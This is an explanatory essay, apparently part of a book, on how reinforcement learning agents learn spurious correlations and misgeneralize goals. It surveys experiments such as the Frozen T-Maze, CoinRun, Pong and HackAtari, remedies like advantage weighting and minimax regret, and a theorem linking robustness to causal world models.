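*Bad Habits* tests agents in three grid worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. The signal then disappears, but the agent can remember it. In Diversion, a grid of seven columns and two rows, the agent can see exactly where it is, so it does not need memory.

| Environment | What the agent can ignore on its usual route | How the test disrupts the route |
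|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal, if it always takes one path for green and another for purple | Ice in the middle makes it slip from one path to the other |
| Key2Door | Whether it has fetched the key | It starts in the second-to-last cell |
| Diversion | Which row it is in, because it always stays in the top one | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

Suau and colleagues trained ten agents per condition with DQN, the off-policy algorithm from the barometer experiment, and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy algorithm. The results followed the same pattern in all three environments. PPO's scores at first improved in both the normal environment and the test, but once the agent committed to a route, its test score began to fall while its normal score stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both, even long after it had settled on a policy.

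To check that PPO's agents were ignoring the signal, the researchers gave the network the same observations twice, changing only the colour in its memory, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. At the start of training, the colour made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the T-Maze, near the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the colour's effect at the starting point had steadily grown. The agent had learned to use the signal where it needed it, then unlearned this as its route became fixed.

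This makes policy confounding mainly a problem of late training, because the agent keeps meeting cases in which the signal matters while its policy is still changing. The risk is greatest when a neural network trains on a narrow set of trajectories, as happens with on-policy methods once the policy has settled. A table with a separate entry for every state would not have this problem, because learning about one state would not change the entry for another.

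The simplest remedies keep the agent's experience broad. DQN passed the tests when its replay memory had room for 100,000 experiences, but when it kept only the latest 10,000, its test scores fell as training went on. Its random exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small memory held nothing from that period. In the T-Maze, the small memory was enough if DQN kept acting at random 10% of the time. PPO also kept its test performance there when random actions replaced 20% of its own. Similar noise helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues don't say why, but a plausible reason is that an occasional random step rarely gets an agent all the way to the door without the key, whereas in Diversion a single step can put it in the other row.

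Exploration may also be unsafe outside a simulator, and enough noise can change which policy is best. For example, a path along a cliff edge is no longer a good route if the agent sometimes stumbles.

### Robots that take over from strangers

Suau and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is in realistic tasks, but they count an earlier experiment with simulated robots as a simple form of it. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to move robots such as a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". They then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run.

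Humanoid agents trained with PPO normally failed 3.9% of the time, but they failed 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. With the off-policy algorithms, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0% for SAC and from 0.62% to 60.5% for TD3. Each agent had developed its own posture for keeping its balance and often fell when it started from another agent's posture. The ant, which is much harder to knock over, failed at most about 10% of the time with any of the algorithms.

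This is good evidence that agents can master a task along their own trajectories yet fail elsewhere, and that off-policy learning alone doesn't prevent this. It is weaker evidence of policy confounding, because a robot that falls over in an unfamiliar posture may be relying on a spurious correlation or may simply never have learned what to do there. Unlike the colour test in the T-Maze, Lan and colleagues' experiments did not change one variable while holding the others fixed. They also found that broader experience helps. When they sometimes restarted SAC agents during training from points on the agents' own earlier trajectories, failure rates fell to less than a third in most settings.

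Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm, so along the best routes the agent can tell which way to move from the colour alone. This correlation disappears if the agent visits all four arms under every colour. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with pure exploration, and the agent then learns to solve the task from wherever it ends up. This improved performance in new environments with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

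When they added variety carelessly, by putting random moves into DQN's replay memory, performance in new environments improved slightly, but the agent's value estimates became less accurate on average. DQN computes its training targets partly from its own estimates, which can be badly wrong in states it has rarely visited, and wrong targets can create new spurious correlations.

### Giving rare experience more weight

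Suau's 2025 paper shows that a standard part of many on-policy algorithms can reduce policy confounding without any extra exploration. A policy-gradient algorithm makes each action it has tried more or less likely according to some weight. The weight could be Q(s, a), the return that followed the action. Most algorithms instead use the *advantage*

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the state's value under the current policy. Subtracting V doesn't change the update on average, but it makes the update less noisy.

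Now suppose the network that estimates V has come to use only the representation Φ(s), such as the position. Its estimate is then an average over every state and action that share that position. If the pair (s, a) makes up a share P(s, a | Φ(s)) of those cases, and Q̃ is the average value of all the others, then

V(Φ(s)) = P(s, a | Φ(s)) × Q(s, a) + (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × Q̃

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives Suau's result:

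A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage. Suppose that at position 6 the agent moves right with the key in 99% of cases, for a value of 1, and moves right without it in the other 1%, for a value of 0. (This leaves out moves to the left.)

| Pair at position 6 | Share of cases | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right with the key | 0.99 | 1 | (1 − 0.99) × (1 − 0) = 0.01 |
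| Move right without the key | 0.01 | 0 | (1 − 0.01) × (0 − 1) = −0.99 |

With the raw values as weights, 99 cases out of 100 each push the network toward moving right with a weight of 1, and the remaining case has a weight of 0 and changes nothing. The network's input is mostly the same with or without the key, so those 99 pushes also make moving right more likely when the agent has no key. With advantages as weights, the 99 common cases have a combined weight of 0.99 and the rare case has a weight of −0.99, so the network can fit both only by making its action depend on whether the agent has the key.

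Suau also calculated the advantages for the full task, which includes moves to the left. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is at position 6. Its advantage for moving right there is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. This agent is almost never at position 6 without the key, so the −0.994 rarely applies. The benefit of using advantages at this stage probably comes mostly from the 0.006, which means the agent barely reinforces a route it has already mastered, whereas with raw values every successful trip strengthens the habit.

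Suau trained PPO and a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, on either raw values or advantages in the same three environments. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the normal environments and the tests, while those trained on raw values did poorly in the tests. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using the colour signal throughout the maze and kept taking various routes, while those trained on raw values settled on one path for each colour. The advantage weighting and the broader experience that came with it could each explain the better test results, and the experiments don't separate the two.

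Larger batches, which put more experience in each update, helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. A small batch may contain no rare cases. In the example above, 32 cases from position 6 would all be common ones about 72% of the time.

Normalization had a bigger effect. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, and agents trained this way did badly in the tests. Suau suggests that this is why PPO failed in the earlier paper even though it used advantages. The explanation fits the arithmetic, because rescaling preserves the ratio between the advantages of rare and common cases in the same batch, but inflates tiny advantages to the standard size when a batch contains only common cases.

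The formula applies when Q is estimated at least partly from the returns the agent actually received, which depend on the full state. If a network estimated Q from the position alone, the result would not hold in this form. Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks and says that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation.

### Why the barometer gave the opposite result

On-policy learning failed in the corridor and off-policy learning succeeded, while the reverse happened with the barometer. The results differed because the agent's input contained the fact it needed in only one of the two tasks.

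In the corridor task, the agent could see or remember whether it had the key. The danger was that its network would stop using this information. Old experience in a replay memory helped because it included trips to the door without the key, which the network could distinguish from successful trips.

The replay memory in the barometer task was also varied, but DQN received the same input whether a reading was genuine or forced, so more variety of this kind would not have helped.

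A2C, the on-policy algorithm, learned never to press the button, so every high reading it then encountered was genuine. Relying on that pattern is also policy confounding, though here it is useful. If someone else pressed the button before the dog looked, a dog trained with A2C would presumably trust the reading and go out without a coat. Ashton did not run this out-of-trajectory test.

On-policy learning is therefore more vulnerable when narrow experience hides the importance of something the agent can observe, while off-policy learning is more vulnerable when varied experience mixes cases the agent can't distinguish. Neither weakness is inevitable. PPO passed the corridor test when it used unnormalized advantages, and DQN failed it when it had a small replay memory.

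### How far acting gets an agent

The corridor example is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's theorem about agents that learn from their own experience. Once the agent's routine was fixed, moving right at position 6 did cause the reward on every trip. The theorem is about do(action), given everything the agent observes and believes, while policy confounding is about do(representation), or what would happen if the agent reached a situation matching its simplified description in some other way.

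The simplification can even distort an agent's estimates of its own actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that enters a forest and is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. To save computation, it then builds a model that predicts reward from its planned actions alone, without being given the kind of bear.

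In its experience, "visit the forest, then hug" has nearly always earned 1, so the model predicts a reward close to 1. The true value of committing to that plan in advance is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25

If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it should, because even the right response to each bear earns only 0.5 on average. But an agent that plans with this model goes to the forest. The bear is a confounder, just as the player's injury was for the coach, even though all the data came from the agent's own actions. The policy that produced the data took the bear as input, and the model does not.

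Rezende and colleagues fix this by giving the model a variable from inside the agent that lies between the agent's observations and its actions. The designers can choose such a variable because they built the agent. This keeps the model small and blocks the bear's hidden influence on the action.

Acting in the world is therefore not generally enough for an agent to learn causes. Its compressed model may omit something the policy responded to, and the agent may not visit the states where a neglected variable matters. If an agent has walked to the door with the key a thousand times, it has correctly observed what happens when it moves right each time, but it has no recent evidence that the key affects the outcome.

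## Game-playing agents that follow the wrong object

In the corridor, the agent's own routine tied its position to the key. In many video games, the game itself ties two things together, as when a coin always lies at the end of the level or an opponent always moves with the ball. An agent that learns from the screen can then score well by following either one.

### The coin at the end of the level

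*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply of new ones is practically endless.

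Langosco and colleagues used this game for the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents with PPO, the on-policy algorithm from the corridor experiments, on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place without training the agents further. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They did this consistently across ten training runs with different random starting points.

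Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than such an agent would, so they may not have been entirely indifferent to it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The gap could reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

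The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, the network that estimates values during PPO's training, had learned to value a place. Its estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy had learned to move in a particular direction, so neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that, because the policy and critic can learn different things, a policy could go wrong even if its critic had learned the correct values.

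They also propose a formal way to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from ordinary incompetence. Let τ be the agent's trajectory in the new environment, and compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) with p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The probability p_agt is how likely the trajectory is if it came from an agent pursuing a reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions with weights η(R). The probability p_dev is how likely the trajectory is if it came from a "device", a policy d that need not pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt is on average greater than p_dev.

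In a small grid, the researchers could calculate the probability that a trajectory came from a goal-directed agent. It was 0.9999 for a trajectory that went directly to the goal's old location, the same as for one that found the new location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence of goal-directedness is the agent's visible competence.

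In another of their games, the substitute goal was a means to the real one. An agent in a maze collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

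### What the training levels left open

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could not have learned from its experience whether the designers wanted it to reach the coin or the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues largely accept this objection. In one of their mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which Langosco and colleagues count as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that reinforcement learning prefers correlations to causes. It is a weaker defence of the trained agent, because designers will seldom know every pair of goals that their training fails to separate.

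*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) systematically studies what agents pursue when the training data don't determine the goal. Brown and Young used PPO to train 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, to find an object such as a red cross in a maze. They then trained copies of each agent further on eight possible second goals, which gave 108 agents including the original 12. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes it had not seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

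Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The opposite happened with the yellow gem, although both experiments trained neural networks on images with PPO. Such biases probably depend on details like the particular shapes and colours used. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black had the weakest.

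Agents also kept favouring features of their first goal after a second round of training, even when those features were no longer related to reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about any new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would learn to value black less than if its first goal had not been a cross. The order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young trained new agents, but the algorithm and kind of task were much the same as in 2021, so their results do more to explain the earlier failures than to test whether newer methods avoid them.

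The objection is no longer convincing once some of the training levels separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of every level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze where the agent looked for cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

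### An opponent that gives away the ball

Atari's *Pong* is a simple video game version of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Reinforcement learning agents mastered it long ago, and people naturally assumed that the agents tracked the ball.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. They start from a list of the objects on the screen and compute relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree then picks the action by checking those relations one after another. In *Pong*, the tree moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

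This works because the game's code makes the computer-controlled opponent follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. The researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball. Like the barometer in Ashton's problem, the paddle indicates something it does not control.

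Delfosse and colleagues checked whether the agents relied on this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The ball behaved as before, and the agents needed only to watch it, but their scores fell to the level of random play. This happened both to the SCoBots and to ordinary neural networks that learned from the raw image.

An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself confuse an agent. A second test avoids this by keeping the opponent in view but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its position no longer indicates where the ball is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect on several algorithms. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and DQN's from 19 to −15.

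Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting neural networks, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. For *Pong* agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents played the game properly. But an importance map shows only that an object matters, not what the network uses it for. An agent that used the ball to tell when a shot was coming and the opponent's paddle to tell where would produce the same map as an agent that followed the ball, so only changing the game could distinguish them.

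### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts across many Atari games. The source code of these games isn't public, so their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. It offers 224 variations of 33 games, and the main experiment used 32 variations of 17 games. They tested six deep learning algorithms: DQN, three extensions of it (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game only.

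Most of the variations were meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. Here are the scores of three of the algorithms before and after the change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's character is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
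| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Perhaps the strangest case is *Freeway*, in which the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN never got the chicken across when the cars were stopped, even though this left hardly anything to do.

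To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, R, from the agent's score, M, and calculate

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

A result of −100% means that the agent is no better than random play. If random play in *Pong* scores about −20.7 in both versions, PPO's change is (5.7 − 38.7)/38.7, or −85%. IMPALA was the most robust of the six algorithms and still averaged above expert human players across the variations, but it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games chosen for comparison with people. The other algorithms did worse. Not every variation caused a large drop, however. For example, turning all the blocks in *Breakout* red made little difference to PPO.

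An agent that fails in a changed game may have understood the original and just be poor at adapting. Earlier studies could not rule this out because they made the games harder, and people struggle with harder games too. Blüml and colleagues argue that simplifying the games avoids this problem, because an agent that can cross a busy road needs no new skills to cross an empty one.

The researchers recruited a control group of 128 people, aged 18 to 73, to check that the variations were easier. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, sharply in most of them. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation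 changed the maze. The scores of every deep learning agent available for *Ms. Pac-Man* fell more than the people's did.

This answers the claim that the variations were harder, but the comparison favors people. The participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, and they had practiced so little that they were probably still improving anyway, while the agents' policies were fixed. People also already knew what a parked car is. Each agent had learned a single game from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about systems with broad prior training, despite the paper's title.

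A fall in score also doesn't show what an agent had been relying on. When a boxer turns red, the agent may do worse because the network no longer recognizes the player's character, not because it is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Kangaroo*, the intended goal is to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys probably removed most of their points. Those agents had found a real cause of reward, and the fault was in the scoring. HackAtari is strong evidence that high scores can depend on incidental features of a game. *Pong* is stronger evidence for one particular shortcut, because the researchers could read the policy, find the correlation in the game and break it.

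### Seeking out the levels where the goals diverge

If a few levels with a moved coin can correct an agent, a training method could try to find such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this idea in theory and in small mazes. In one of them, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. A level is *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the substitute goal (going to the corner) can do badly on the true goal (reaching the cheese).

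Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and going to the corner is worse than pursuing the intended goal in only 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can produce this mouse.

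The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after the shift. Let C be the loss that pursuing the substitute goal can cause in such a level, and let ε be how far from the optimum training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy counts as successfully trained but pursues the substitute goal after the shift and falls short of the best return by more than βC. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this policy.

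The alternative is to minimize regret, the measure from the casino problem, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to minimize this worst-case regret. A mouse that goes to the corner can no longer do well in training just because distinguishing levels are rare, since the adversary can present them all the time. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also be within ε of the best return after any shift among the levels the adversary could choose. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy can play every level perfectly and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level.

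The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In the cheese maze and a version of the keys-and-chests game, agents given ordinary training on a random mix of levels learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In a third environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. These results also answer the objection about ambiguous training data more fully, because agents could learn the wrong goal even when the data showed which goal earned the reward, if that evidence was rare.

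Regret-based methods usually did better. The simpler method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages.

The weak point was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best score the agent could have achieved. When the researchers calculated that score exactly for each maze, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every share above zero. In most tasks nobody can calculate it, so the practical substitute is the best score the agent has ever had in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The agent rarely got a high score by chance when chests were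 scarce, so its estimated regret was low in the levels it most needed to practise.

The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the wrong goal might be, but it does need levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. If the original mix contains none, storing and replaying levels cannot help, although ACCEL succeeded even then when its edits could create them. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong there. If they are, a search for high regret could concentrate training on the faulty cases.

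### Taking the misleading feature away

A more direct remedy for *Pong* is to hide the opponent from the agent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects given to their agents, then retrained the agents. The retrained agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from depending on the opponent's position.

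Giving an agent a list of objects does not solve the problem by itself, since the original SCoBots had such a list but relied on the wrong object. In the HackAtari tests, changes of colour did not affect object-based agents, but they still failed under most changes to the way a game worked. SCoBots did best, with performance falling by 20% overall and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The main benefit of such agents may be that people can inspect them. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the same idea to a small grid where, during training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policies are decision trees, so a reader can check whether the agent's choices depend on the goal's position.

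da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build the removal into the algorithm. Their CausalPPO is a version of PPO that ignores spurious features "by construction". They tested it on variants of CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, to which they had added spurious features, and they report a gap reduction of 99.8–100%. The near-perfect figure is not very surprising. A policy that cannot use a feature cannot be misled by it, so success is almost guaranteed once somebody has identified the right features to remove. In CartPole the researchers had put them there themselves. In *Pong*, agents had been playing for years before anyone noticed that the opponent's paddle was one.

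A designer can delete the opponent in *Pong* from the input, but some shortcuts do not depend on an object that can be removed. The CoinRun policy had learned to run right, and it kept running after it had passed through the wall, so hiding the wall would probably not have made it turn back for the coin.

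## A proof that agents robust to every change have learned causes

The agents in CoinRun and *Pong* failed when researchers changed a single feature of the game. An agent that coped with every such change would presumably have to know what affects what. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a formal version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under every intervention on its environment, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. If the agent always makes the best possible choice, the reconstruction is exact.

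The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows that some best controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state. It is known for a stronger claim, similar to Richens and Everitt's, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem doesn't prove this, because the function could give the same action in every state. Many trained networks adapt to new tasks although nobody built a causal model into them. Richens and Everitt therefore assume nothing about how the agent learns or reasons, and their theorem depends only on how well it performs.

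### The theorem and its conditions

A *causal Bayesian network* consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*. Each variable has a table with the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the entries gives the probability of any overall situation:

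P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

An intervention that sets a variable removes that variable's factor from the product and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the same way, when the clinic fixed the treatment, this replaced the doctors' rule but didn't change the biology. The network therefore predicts the result of every intervention on its variables.

A decision task adds a decision, which the agent makes after observing some of the variables, and a utility U, which is a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result, as in the casino. For a policy π and an intervention σ, it is

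E[U | best policy for σ] − E[U | π, σ]

The theorem requires this to be at most δ for every *local intervention*, which changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables. The rule might set the variable to a constant, move an object three steps to the left, or swap yes and no. The experimenter can also mix interventions, applying each with some probability, and can hide some of the agent's inputs. This is a severe demand, because mixtures of this kind can give the environment's variables any distribution at all. In return, an observer who knows the agent's policy under all of them can work out a network whose probabilities P′ satisfy

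|P′(v | parents of v) − P(v | parents of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable that influences the utility. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The result has several conditions. The agent knows which intervention has taken place, so its policy can depend on σ as well as on its observations. Its decision affects the utility directly but does not change the utility's other causes. For example, a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. No single policy is best in every version of the environment, since otherwise the agent could always give the same answer and would have nothing to learn. The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables. This list must include all common causes, but the agent need not observe every variable on it.

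Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes a few finely balanced ones. For example, suppose one variable affects how widely another varies but not its average, and the agent's expected score depends only on that average. Changing the first variable then never changes the best decision, so the agent's choices give no information about it.

### Finding a hidden probability

Suppose an agent predicts each day whether it will rain. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it sees nothing before it answers. It rains on 80% of days, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The agent's best answer is "rain", and from this the experimenter can infer only that the probability of rain is above one half.

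Now the experimenter gains control of the weather and forces it to stay dry on a randomly chosen fraction q of days. The agent knows q but not which days they are. The chance of rain falls to 0.8 × (1 − q), and the agent should switch its answer to "dry" when this reaches one half:

0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.375

The experimenter raises q gradually, sees the agent switch at 0.375, and reasons backwards:

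P(rain) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

The point at which the agent changes its answer reveals a probability that it never stated. If it had started by answering "dry", the experimenter would have forced rain instead.

The same method works for other utilities. At the switching point, the agent's expected gain from predicting rain on untouched days equals its expected loss on forced days. On an untouched day, "rain" scores 0.8 on average and "dry" scores 0.2, a gain of 0.6. On a forced day, "rain" scores 1 less than "dry". Setting (1 − q) × 0.6 = q × 1 again gives q = 0.375. The experimenter must know how answers are scored to write this equation, which is why the theorem requires a known utility. Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by trying many random mixtures and counting how often the agent gives each answer.

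### From one probability to the whole network

A single probability doesn't reveal any causes, so suppose air pressure affects both the rain and a barometer, as in Ashton's problem. The pressure is low on 87.5% of days. It rains on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, so it still rains on 80% of days overall. The barometer is right 90% of the time.

In ordinary records, rain follows 89% of low readings and only 45% of high ones, so the barometer looks like a possible cause of rain. The experimenter tests this by setting each variable in turn and finding the new switching point, with the reading hidden from the agent:

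| What the experimenter sets | Agent's first answer | Point at which it switches | Implied chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rain | 37.5% of days forced dry | 0.8 |
| Barometer, to low or to high | Rain | 37.5% of days forced dry | 0.8 |
| Pressure, to low | Rain | 44.4% of days forced dry | 0.9 |
| Pressure, to high | Dry | 44.4% of days forced wet | 0.1 |

The switching point changes when the experimenter sets the pressure, but not when they set the barometer. To check that a variable is a direct cause and doesn't act through another variable, the experimenter changes it while holding everything else fixed. This gives the arrow from pressure to rain, and the last two rows give rain's table.

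The experimenter can now move one step upstream and find out how often the pressure is low. If that fraction is x, then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.8, so x = (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875

If the season affected the pressure, the experimenter would repeat this calculation for each season. The experimenter uses the numbers in each table to calculate the next one, so they can work backwards from the utility through all of its causes.

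The barometer has no effect on rain, but it matters to an agent that can see it. To find out how reliable it is, the experimenter lets the agent see the reading and tosses a biased coin each day. On heads, the experimenter forces low pressure and rain, and lets the barometer respond. On tails, the experimenter forces dry weather and sets the reading to low. An agent that sees a low reading has to judge which of these happened. If heads has probability h, it should switch from "dry" to "rain" when

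0.9 × h = 1 − h, so h = 0.526

A perfect barometer would make it switch at 0.5, so the difference reveals that this one is right 90% of the time.

The observer has now recovered the entire network, including variables the agent never saw, using only one-word forecasts. This network is enough to answer every question about these variables on Pearl's level of doing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal network is enough to work out a policy with low regret under any such intervention.

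### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch a little early or a little late. In the rain problem, the expected scores of the two answers differ by 0.6 − 1.6q. If the agent may lose up to 0.08, it can switch at any q between 0.325 and 0.425, and the experimenter's estimate of the chance of rain can fall between 0.74 and 0.87. The reconstructed graph may therefore omit the arrow for a weak cause that shifts this chance by only a few percentage points, but the proof shows that it won't include false arrows.

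Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks. Each had two decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. Their simulated agents made the better decision unless the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case they picked at random. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the correct direction of causation in about 90% of tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for the method, but the researchers calculated the agents' decisions instead of training agents, so the simulation provides no evidence about what training produces.

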